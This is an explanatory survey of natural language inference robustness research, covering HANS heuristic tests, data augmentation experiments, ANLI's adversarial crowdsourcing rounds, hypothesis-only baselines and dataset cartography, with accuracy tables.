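McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Each of the first three seemed especially likely to adopt one of the heuristics because of how it represents a sentence. DA (Decomposable Attention) matches the words of the two sentences without information about their order, which suits the overlap heuristic. ESIM reads the words in sequence, which suits the subsequence heuristic. SPINN receives each sentence with a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical units, and combines words into phrases according to that tree, which suits the constituent heuristic. The fourth model was BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

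| Model | MNLI test set | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The separate results for the two halves of HANS show that the models answered "entailment" to nearly everything, as they would if they followed the heuristics. Over the whole set, their accuracy averages 50% to 55%, about what guessing would give. Linguists who had not seen HANS before got 97% of a sample right, so the sentences can be judged correctly.

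All four models failed on all three heuristics, so the expected match between particular models and particular heuristics was weak. The match is clearest for DA, which can't distinguish a sentence from a rearrangement of its words. SPINN did slightly better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence pairs, perhaps because the hypotheses in those pairs are not units in its parse trees.

BERT's accuracy varied a great deal between the 15 non-entailment subcases. The pairs below follow the HANS templates.

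| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The judge thanked the actor. | The actor thanked the judge. | 0 |
| Overlap | The judge was thanked by the actor. | The judge thanked the actor. | 0 |
| Overlap | The judge thanked the actor who the banker saw. | The actor thanked the banker. | 18 |
| Overlap | The judge near the actor thanked the banker. | The banker thanked the actor. | 25 |
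| Overlap | The judge thanked the actor and the banker. | The actor thanked the banker. | 39 |
| Subsequence | The actor paid in the office danced. | The actor paid in the office. | 0 |
| Subsequence | The judge who thanked the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1 |
| Subsequence | The judge heard the actor danced. | The judge heard the actor. | 2 |
| Subsequence | The judge near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 6 |
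| Subsequence | Before the judge moved the actor danced. | The judge moved the actor. | 10 |
| Constituent | If the judge slept, the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 0 |
| Constituent | The judge slept, or the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1 |
| Constituent | Probably the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 8 |
| Constituent | The judge said that the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 22 |
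| Constituent | If the judge slept, the actor danced. | The judge slept. | 50 |

The last figure is 49% in the paper's main text and 50% in its appendix. The figure covers "if" and similar expressions, such as "unless".

BERT's two best results on non-entailment sentences were for conjunctions and for clauses under "if", but only the second suggests that it learned something about the difference between entailment and non-entailment. It answered "non-entailment" for 39% of the conjunctions where that was correct and for 23% of those where it was not, so it could hardly tell them apart. That 23% was its highest error rate in the entailment half of HANS. For clauses under "if", it answered "non-entailment" about half the time, but it almost never did so for clauses under words like "because", where the sentence does entail the clause. Even so, it got none of the main clauses that follow an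 "if" clause right.

A model may fail on HANS both because it relies on word overlap and because it can't handle the constructions that make the overlap heuristic fail. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports that BERT-base, trained on MNLI, got 12.9% accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS. The same model got 82.5% on non-entailment pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words were also in the premise. The paper suggests that HANS is harder partly because it uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that start with "probably". The comparison probably exaggerates this effect, since up to a fifth of the words in the MNLI hypotheses can be new, and a new "not" may be enough to give the label away.

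### Training data or architecture

McCoy and colleagues thought the failures came from both the models' designs and their training data, but put more weight on the data. SPINN did slightly better than DA and ESIM with the same training data, which shows that design matters. For BERT, they pointed to tests by Yoav Goldberg in which the same model did well at making verbs agree with their subjects. A model that does this must have some way to tell subjects from objects, yet BERT got 0% on subject-object swaps. Fine-tuning on MNLI is unlikely to have erased that ability, because MNLI is much smaller than BERT's pre-training data. More likely, the fine-tuning did too little to train BERT to use it.

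An earlier experiment on a different model had led to the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) paired premises such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" with a hypothesis that either repeated the premise or swapped "woman" and "man", which makes it a contradiction. InferSent, trained on SNLI, got 50.4% of these pairs right and mostly answered "entailment". In SNLI, only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the highest word overlap are contradictions, so predicting entailment for such pairs was a reasonable rule to learn. When they retrained InferSent on SNLI plus 40,000 pairs from their whole set, which also has comparisons with "less" and "not", it got nearly 100% of new comparisons right and did as well on SNLI as before.

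In *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser*, Pang, Lin and Smith (2019) trained some models on SciTail, a set of science questions turned into NLI pairs, and tested them on HANS. ESIM now made the opposite mistake, getting 88–94% of the non-entailment pairs right, depending on the heuristic, but only 10–15% of the entailment pairs. Its design was the same, so the change in training data must have reversed its answers.

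BERT trained on SciTail still answered "entailment" almost every time and got at most 1.3% of the non-entailment pairs right for any heuristic. Nobody wrote SciTail's sentences to fit a label, so crowdworkers' habits can't be the only cause of the problem. Pang and colleagues also gave models information from a program that analyses grammar. This raised the models' overall accuracy on HANS by only 1 to 3 points, which suggests that a lack of grammatical information was not the main obstacle.

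### Adding HANS-like examples to the training data

If MNLI has too few counterexamples, adding some should help. McCoy and colleagues generated another 30,000 pairs from the same 30 subcases and added them to MNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%. The *HANS* repository has the test pairs and the extra training pairs in separate files, with no overlap. The table gives accuracy in percent after retraining on the larger set, and MNLI test accuracy before and after.

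| Model | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT-base | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

All four models also got at least 92% of the entailment pairs right for every heuristic. Only DA still failed in large numbers, and this failure does come from its design. DA ignores word order, so no amount of training data can teach it to tell "The judge thanked the actor" from "The actor thanked the judge".

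The other results show that the models can represent the distinctions in HANS, but not that they learned to make inferences from sentence structure, since a model could memorise which label goes with which template. Some templates make this very easy. In *templates.py*, a hypothesis that doesn't start with "the" always comes from the subcase with adjectives, as in "Tourists helped the lawyer", so its label is always entailment. Tu and colleagues found that pre-trained models quickly reached 100% when trained directly on part of HANS and tested on the rest. The same models struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, a paraphrase detection dataset whose sentence pairs also have high word overlap but are longer and more varied.

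### Transfer to withheld subcases

To check for memorisation, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 subcases out of the extra training data and tested the models on those six, so that every subcase was left out once. BERT's average accuracy on the withheld non-entailment subcases rose to 56%, from 12% after training on MNLI alone. On the withheld entailment subcases, it fell from 98% to 73%. Part of the improvement therefore came from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often in general.

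The individual results for BERT range from complete success to complete failure:

| Withheld subcase | Correct label | MNLI only (%) | With the other HANS-like examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| Sentence after "probably" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Sentence after "certainly" | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
| Clause under "if" | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
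| Clause under "because" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| Clause after "said that" | Non-entailment | 22 | 98 |
| Clause after "remembered that" | Entailment | 99 | 43 |
| Passive, roles reversed | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |
| Passive, roles kept | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

The adverbs are the best evidence that BERT learned something general. It had seen neither "probably" nor "certainly" at the start of a sentence in the extra data, but it treated them differently and usually correctly. Its score for "if" was higher, at 100%, but doesn't show that it understood the word. The researchers withheld the "if" and "because" subcases in the same experiment, and BERT answered "non-entailment" to nearly all pairs of both kinds.

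BERT did worst on passives. The researchers withheld the entailment and non-entailment passives in separate experiments, so the extra data always contained passives with only one label. When those were all non-entailment pairs, BERT got every passive entailment pair wrong, including pairs it had got right before, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors". It had probably learned that a passive premise means non-entailment. When the extra data had only entailment passives, it made the opposite mistake. Adding counterexamples can therefore create a new cue if each construction appears with only one label, much as removing easy pairs from a dataset can.

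McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on the same-word comparisons from Dasgupta and colleagues. These were a harder test because HANS has no comparisons, and because they use different vocabulary and many are implausible. The extra training data raised accuracy on non-entailment pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short. Accuracy on entailment pairs stayed at 100%, so the gain here did not come from a general shift towards "non-entailment".

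### How few counterexamples are enough

Training on 30,000 extra pairs may teach a model new grammar, so the results can't show whether BERT already represented the grammar it needed. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used far fewer pairs and compared two explanations. If BERT represents the grammar but hasn't learned to use it for NLI, a few examples of one construction should also improve its results on others. If it lacks the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction.

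They took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object, without checking whether the result sounded natural. For example, they turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage". They used each original as a premise and its swapped version as the hypothesis, and labeled the pair non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained BERT-base 15 times with each number. The baseline is an average over 100 training runs, because accuracy on HANS varies from run to run. The table gives accuracy in percent on non-entailment pairs, except in the last row.

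| HANS pairs | No extra pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Overlap, prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Overlap, relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Overlap, passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
| All subsequence | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| All constituent | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Overlap, correct label entailment | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |

With 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT got all the swaps right and also improved on prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which the new pairs did not target. It did equally well on MNLI with and without the new pairs. Scrambling the words of both sentences and assigning random labels had no such effect, so BERT needed pairs that showed how word order matters. Min and colleagues conclude that, for these constructions, BERT already represented the relevant grammar but had not learned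 to use it for the task.

That explanation doesn't cover everything. Accuracy on passives remained far below 50%, and Min and colleagues think BERT may not represent them well enough. Their extra passive examples helped even less than the swaps did. Accuracy on pairs for the subsequence and constituent heuristics improved only a little. As in the withheld-subcase experiments, lower accuracy on entailment pairs offset some of the gain. With 405 swaps, BERT's overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 63%.

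Tu and colleagues did the reverse and removed counterexamples from MNLI. They deleted non-entailment pairs, starting with those in which the largest share of hypothesis words also occur in the premise. Once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The few counterexamples in MNLI had therefore helped more than McCoy and colleagues expected, at least for pre-trained models.

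BERT needed pre-training to do better than the other models on HANS. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether its advantage came from its design or from having seen much more text. Tu and colleagues later trained the same design on MNLI with and without pre-training, and it averaged 62.5% on HANS with pre-training and 49.9% without.

Their 62.5% is also well above the 53.8% they give for McCoy and colleagues' BERT, mainly because they trained for longer. Accuracy on MNLI's development set levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. BERT needed more passes to learn the rare counterexamples than the typical pairs, so developers who stop training when the MNLI score stops improving will get a model that relies more on word overlap than it has to.

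## Having people write examples that fool a model: ANLI

For ANLI, Nie and colleagues had crowdworkers look for models' weaknesses over three rounds, a procedure they called HAMLET (Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training). McCoy and colleagues had to guess the weaknesses before they could build HANS.

They also wanted a benchmark that would stay difficult for longer. Models reached human-level scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks that includes MNLI, in less than a year, according to Facebook AI's *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset* (2020), the announcement of ANLI. The company called a task built this way "impossible to saturate". That is true at most of the procedure, because researchers can always collect another round, whereas the three published test sets are fixed.

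### One round, step by step

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk sees a premise of several sentences, which the ANLI paper calls the context, and a target label. The instructions describe the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither of the two.
2. The worker writes a hypothesis that should have the target label.
3. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label.
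4. If the model chose the target label, the worker tries again with the same premise and label. The limit was 5 tries in round 1 and 10 in later rounds.
5. If the model chose another label, the worker explains why it might have gone wrong.
6. Two other people, the verifiers, label the pair. If only one of them agrees with the writer, a third decides. If two verifiers agree on a different label, theirs replaces the writer's. If there is still no agreement, the researchers discard the pair.

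The verifiers are necessary because a worker can seem to fool a model by writing a hypothesis that doesn't have the target label, in which case the model may be right. Workers earned a bonus only for errors that other people had confirmed. The researchers also raised the pay as the rounds became harder.

A published example from round 2 went through all six steps. The premise is a Wikipedia passage that defines a melee weapon as one used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered "entailment". The worker explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat. The first two verifiers disagreed, one choosing contradiction and the other neutral, and a third chose contradiction. The pair is now in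 the development set. The model may have relied on word overlap, since most of the hypothesis's words are also in the premise, but one wrong answer isn't enough to show that.

The development and test sets contain only verified model errors. The training set also contains pairs that the model got right, whose labels nobody checked, and pairs for which the verifiers overruled the writer. About 16,000 of the 169,000 examples that workers wrote (9.5%) were verified errors. Since 6,400 of these went into the development and test sets, only about 6% of the training examples can be verified errors. The training set is also less balanced than the test set, with 42% neutral pairs and 26% contradictions.

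### Three rounds against stronger models

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT-Large | Group of RoBERTa models | Stronger group of RoBERTa models |
| Adversary's training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Sources of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, WikiHow, an older NLI dataset (RTE) |
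| Number of premises | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Verified errors, share of all examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Tries per verified example, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Seconds per verified example, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) |

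FEVER is a dataset of claims and the Wikipedia evidence for or against them, which the researchers used in an NLI version.

The RoBERTa models in each group were trained with different random seeds. Each time a worker submitted a hypothesis, the system picked one model at random to answer. Nie and colleagues did this to stop workers from exploiting the quirks of a single model. Only the chosen model's answer determined whether a pair counted as an error.

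Some workers wrote examples only for the test set. A model can learn the habits of the people who wrote its training data, so these workers' examples measure how well it does with unfamiliar writers.

ANLI's premises are much longer than those of earlier datasets. Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2022), found that they average 56 words, compared with 20 in MNLI and 14 in SNLI. ANLI's hypotheses average about 10 words, the same as in MNLI.

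The tries and times in the table are hard to compare between rounds, because round 1 had a lower limit on tries and round 3 had more kinds of premises. Rounds 2 and 3 can be compared more fairly on their Wikipedia premises alone. For these, the mean number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4 and the share of verified errors fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, so the third adversary was somewhat harder to fool than the second. But the mean time per verified example fell from 355 to 337 seconds, perhaps because workers had become faster.

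### Results on the three test sets

The table shows accuracy in percent on ANLI's test sets, where guessing would get 33.3%. XLNet is another pre-trained model from 2019, but it was never one of the models that the writers tried to fool.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All | Test-only writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 adversary) | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
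| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 49.3 | 44.2 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 31.1 | 31.4 |
| RoBERTa (round 2 adversary) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 35.8 | 36.8 |
| RoBERTa (round 3 adversary) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 43.7 | 41.4 |
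| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 49.7 |

BERT scores 0% on round 1 because the researchers kept only pairs that this model had got wrong, so the score doesn't measure how hard the examples are. The adversaries of rounds 2 and 3 were groups of models, and each pair had to fool only one member. They therefore score above zero on their own rounds, but their 19.3% and 20.4% are still well below chance. If the workers had found quirks of individual models, the other members would have got most of these pairs right. Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models.

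Training on a round's own examples greatly improved accuracy on that round. Adding the round 2 training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on round 2 from 19.3% to 44.3%, and adding the round 3 data raised its accuracy on round 3 from 20.4% to 44.4%. The model trained on all the data still got fewer than half of the examples in these two rounds right.

With the same training data, RoBERTa beats BERT by 16 points on round 1 but by only about 1 point on rounds 2 and 3, whose examples workers wrote to fool RoBERTa. Comparisons like this are unfair to whichever kind of model the workers were trying to fool.

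Nie and colleagues call the differences between test-only writers and the whole test set negligible, and infer that the models don't rely too much on writing style. The table suggests that the models do rely on it to some extent. RoBERTa did equally well on both when it had seen no ANLI data. The gap appeared only as the researchers added more of ANLI to the training data, and reached 4 points for RoBERTa and 5 for BERT. The whole test set includes the test-only writers' examples, so the gap between these writers and the others must be larger. A different share of easy round 1 examples probably doesn't explain the gap, because BERT's first row, where every round 1 answer is wrong, has almost the same figure for both.

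### Effects on other NLI tests

ANLI contributed little to RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI and MNLI. Trained on just those two datasets, RoBERTa got 92.6% on SNLI, already above the previous record of 91.6%. A version trained on part of ANLI got 92.9%, and Nie and colleagues present its improvement over the record as a benefit of the new data. On the matched half of MNLI's development set, RoBERTa got 90.8% after training on just SNLI and MNLI, compared with 91.0% after training on everything.

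Training on ANLI did not hurt accuracy on SNLI and MNLI either, although its examples are very different from theirs. When ANLI examples replaced an equal number of SNLI and MNLI pairs, RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 1 development set rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, and its results on SNLI and MNLI changed by half a point or less. In another comparison with equal numbers of examples, verified errors were much more useful for training than unverified examples. Models trained only on unverified examples did no better than chance in the later rounds.

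The researchers also tried the stress tests by Naik and colleagues after tuning each model on the development data for the test. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in percent with and without ANLI in its training data. For tests that have two halves, the figures are for the matched half.

| Stress test | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER | With ANLI added |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1 | 80.6 |
| Antonyms | 81.6 | 85.9 |
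| Negation | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Length | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Spelling errors | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Nie and colleagues write that ANLI seems particularly useful for antonyms, numbers, negation and word overlap, but their figures support this only for antonyms and numbers. The negation and word overlap tests add irrelevant phrases such as "and false is not true" after the hypothesis, and ANLI did not make RoBERTa any better at ignoring them. Accuracy on the hard SNLI pairs that Gururangan and colleagues selected also stayed about the same, at 84.7% compared with 84.5%.

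### Scores without the premise

ANLI was a response to cues in earlier datasets, so Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with MNLI's matched development set in the last column.

| Training data | Input | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Premise and hypothesis | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
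| SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SNLI, MNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| ANLI | Premise and hypothesis | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| ANLI | Hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |

Including the premise raises the accuracy of the model trained on all the data by 24 points in round 1, but by only 2.6 points in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The test sets for rounds 2 and 3 have 1,000 and 1,200 examples, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

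Nie and colleagues considered two explanations, that the test examples are very difficult or that the training data is poor. To check the training data, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It got 86.3% on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on nearly six times as many examples from SNLI and MNLI. They concluded that the training data is good, and that the test sets are so hard that the best models can't beat a model that is given only the hypothesis.

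This argument explains why the full model does badly, but not why the hypothesis-only model scores 9 to 16 points above chance. Nie and colleagues attribute those scores to remaining bias in how people phrase hypotheses, and describe them as "slightly above chance". But on rounds 2 and 3, the full model scores only 11 to 16 points above chance.

These cues mostly differ from the ones that models learn from SNLI and MNLI. A hypothesis-only model trained on those two datasets gets 29% to 33% on ANLI, no better than guessing. The way the test examples were selected can explain this. If an adversary answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", contradictions with "not" never fool it and can't get into the test set. The word "not" may then even become a sign that the label isn't contradiction, as can happen when easy pairs are deleted from a dataset. It is unclear how much a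 model could learn this from ANLI's training set, which also keeps the contradictions that failed to fool the adversary.

Larger models can label more examples correctly from the hypothesis alone. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), T5-XXL scored 52.6% on ANLI without the premises, compared with 64.2% on MNLI and 70.9% on SNLI. Some of its correct answers may come from knowledge rather than cues. For example, knowing how the words are spelled is enough to tell that the round 3 hypothesis "Raw is not an anagram of war" is false.

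Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *PECO*, found evidence that the full model did not reach its similar score by using whatever cues remain. They trained their own RoBERTa models, which got 49.8% on round 3 with the premise and 48.1% without it. Models relying on the same cues should mostly get the same examples right, but both were right on only about 27% of the examples, close to the 24% expected if their successes were unrelated. The hypothesis-only model alone was right on another 21%. The full model was therefore working quite differently, though it was only slightly more accurate. Saxon and colleagues still count ANLI among the datasets with a cue problem. Its hypothesis-only score was about 15 points above the majority rate, compared with 38 for SNLI and 24 for MNLI.

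Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) found in *NLI Data Sanity Check* that removing all nouns from the test pairs, or putting the words in random order, also greatly lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa trained on all the training data.

| Test pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Without nouns | 43.7 | 36.0 | 32.4 |
| Words in random order | 35.5 | 33.8 | 36.0 |

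Shuffling a text keeps every word, so a model that only looked for particular words should have done about as well as before. RoBERTa's fall to near chance suggests that it used more than that, but the result isn't conclusive because scrambled text is also unlike anything in the training data. However, Talman and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found BERT-type models much less sensitive to word order on the GLUE tasks.

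However, when Talman and colleagues removed the nouns from the training data and tested RoBERTa on the intact pairs, it still got 57.6% on round 1, 40.3% on round 2 and 41.0% on round 3. The round 3 score is only 3.4 points below the result of normal training and about the same as the hypothesis-only scores. They consider ANLI a better test than MNLI, but think that models can still learn something from it that doesn't depend on the sentences making sense.

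The evidence suggests that ANLI is both very difficult and partly solvable from cues. For the models of 2019, a score in the 40s on rounds 2 and 3 did not by itself show that the model used the premise. Better models did score higher. ALBERT-XXLarge, which Williams, Thrush and Kiela tested after training on the same four datasets, got 57% on the development sets of both rounds, which supports Nie and colleagues' view that the examples were hard but not impossible. Hypothesis-only scores can also rise, as they did with T5-XXL, so the fairest baseline for an ANLI score is the same model trained without the premises.

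### What fooled the models

For each round, Nie and colleagues had an expert tag 500 development examples by the kind of inference they require. Williams, Thrush and Kiela later extended this to all 3,200 development examples, using a hierarchy of 40 finer tags. A linguist spent several hundred hours on this and used a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to find the label, not just because a number or a negation was present. An example can have several tags, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

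| Type of inference | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | John Fox is 63, and the hypothesis puts him under 60 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic (word meaning, negation, "and", comparisons) | Dan burned a steak, and the hypothesis is that it cooked for too long or at too high a temperature | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| Reference | Tim's student is "him" in the premise and "her" in the hypothesis | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
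| Tricky (word order, implied meaning, wordplay) | Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis has "some" | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning (outside facts, plausibility) | A biker hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |

The ANLI paper gives the share of numerical examples in round 3 as 10% in its table and 17% in its text. The figure in the text is probably closer to the truth, because the later annotation gives 20.3%. That is 3.3 points above 17%, and the later figures for rounds 1 and 2 are also 3 to 7 points above the original ones. Numerical examples therefore probably became about half as common between rounds 2 and 3, whereas the table implies that they became less than a third as common.

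In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, the earlier version of their paper, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) explain how training could cause such a fall. Once an adversary has trained on many numerical examples, it should make fewer mistakes with numbers, so workers have to find other weaknesses. RoBERTa's gain on the numerical stress test shows that training on ANLI can help with numbers.

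However, the change in premises explains the fall in round 3 better. The development sets have 2,200 examples with Wikipedia premises, all 2,000 from the first two rounds and 200 from round 3. About 873 of them (39.7%) are numerical. Rounds 1 and 2 account for 793 of these, which leaves 80 of the 200 in round 3, or 40%. Workers fooled the later adversaries less often overall, but their successes with Wikipedia passages involved numbers about as often as before. Fiction has fewer of the dates and ages that fill the short Wikipedia passages, and only 3.5% of the fiction examples are numerical.

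The same calculation gives a different result for basic inferences. Their share rose from 31% in round 1 to 41% in round 2, and was about 42% for the Wikipedia examples in round 3. Rounds 1 and 2 both used Wikipedia, so the rise between them can't be due to new kinds of premises. It may reflect the switch from BERT to a stronger adversary, or workers having learned what to try.

For some examples that involve numbers, the correct label depends on when the example was written. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The label is entailment because the worker wrote the example in 2019. A model that assumes a later date will get it wrong even if its arithmetic is right.

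Some tags are more reliable than others. A second expert tagged 300 of the examples and agreed with the first on 89% of them about whether the inference was numerical, but on only 59% about whether it involved reasoning. The first expert used the reasoning tag for 59% of the 300 examples and the second for 75%, so they would have agreed on about 54% by chance. The 58% figure in Liu and colleagues' objection to ANLI comes from the original tagging of this same broad category, so it depends heavily on who does the tagging.

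Williams, Thrush and Kiela also measured which types remained difficult for models trained on ANLI. ALBERT-XXLarge, the best of the eight they tested, gave the correct label an average probability of 64% for numerical examples, 63% for basic ones, 61% for both reference and reasoning, and 56% for tricky ones. Among the common subtypes in ANLI, models had the most trouble with outside facts, negation, changes in sentence structure and different expressions for the same person or thing. The round mattered more than the type, as ALBERT-XXLarge averaged between 65% and 77% across the five types in round 1, where workers only had to fool BERT, and between 50% and 58% in rounds 2 and 3.

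## Having a language model write examples and people label them: WANLI

ANLI made the crowdworkers' job harder but still relied on them to write every hypothesis. Liu and colleagues thought that crowdworkers can write correct examples and judge them well, but that a small group that has to write huge numbers of sentences quickly reuses a few strategies. So for WANLI, they had GPT-3 write the pairs and asked people only to label them and, where necessary, correct them.

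MNLI partly fits this description. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that 380 people wrote the 402,517 pairs in MNLI's training and matched development sets. One person wrote 9.6% of them, and the five most productive writers wrote 22%. BERT-base labeled 82.9% of the development pairs correctly, and 84.5% when the input also included a code identifying the writer, so knowing who wrote a pair helps a little in predicting its label.

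However, personal style doesn't seem to matter much in MNLI. Geva and colleagues left each of the five most productive writers out of the training data in turn and tested BERT on that person's pairs. Compared with a random split, accuracy was up to 3 points lower for two writers and up to 4.6 points higher for the other three. Moving some of a writer's pairs into the training data barely changed these differences, so they probably reflect how difficult each person's pairs were. MNLI's main problem is more likely the habits most workers share, which hiring more workers would not remove.

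### Data maps

Liu and colleagues needed a way to decide what kinds of pairs GPT-3 should write more of. They used data maps, a method that Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dataset Cartography*. A data map places each training example according to how a model's prediction for it changes during training. After each epoch, which is one pass through the training data, the researchers record the probability p that the model gives to the correct label. Over E epochs, they calculate

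confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability: σ = √[ (1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)² ]

Confidence is the average probability of the correct label, and variability is its standard deviation. Three invented pairs show the main regions of the map:

| Region | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Hard to learn | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
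| Ambiguous | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

"Ambiguous" describes the model's behaviour, and a pair in this region may be clear to a person. Most pairs in SNLI and MNLI are easy to learn.

Many of the hard pairs have wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect wrong labels from confidence alone, and it flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 training pairs. Two of the researchers then labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or too unclear to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged pairs.

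The ambiguous pairs were the most useful for training, though the effect was small. RoBERTa-large trained on the most ambiguous third of MNLI got 66.9% on NLI Diagnostics, a hand-picked set of 1,104 pairs that covers many linguistic phenomena. It got 65.0% after training on all of MNLI and 64.6% after training on a random third. The 1.9-point gain over the full training set is about 21 pairs, and each figure is the best of three training runs. Easy examples are also necessary. On WinoGrande, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of the examples did no better than chance, but it learned once the researchers replaced a tenth of these with easy ones.

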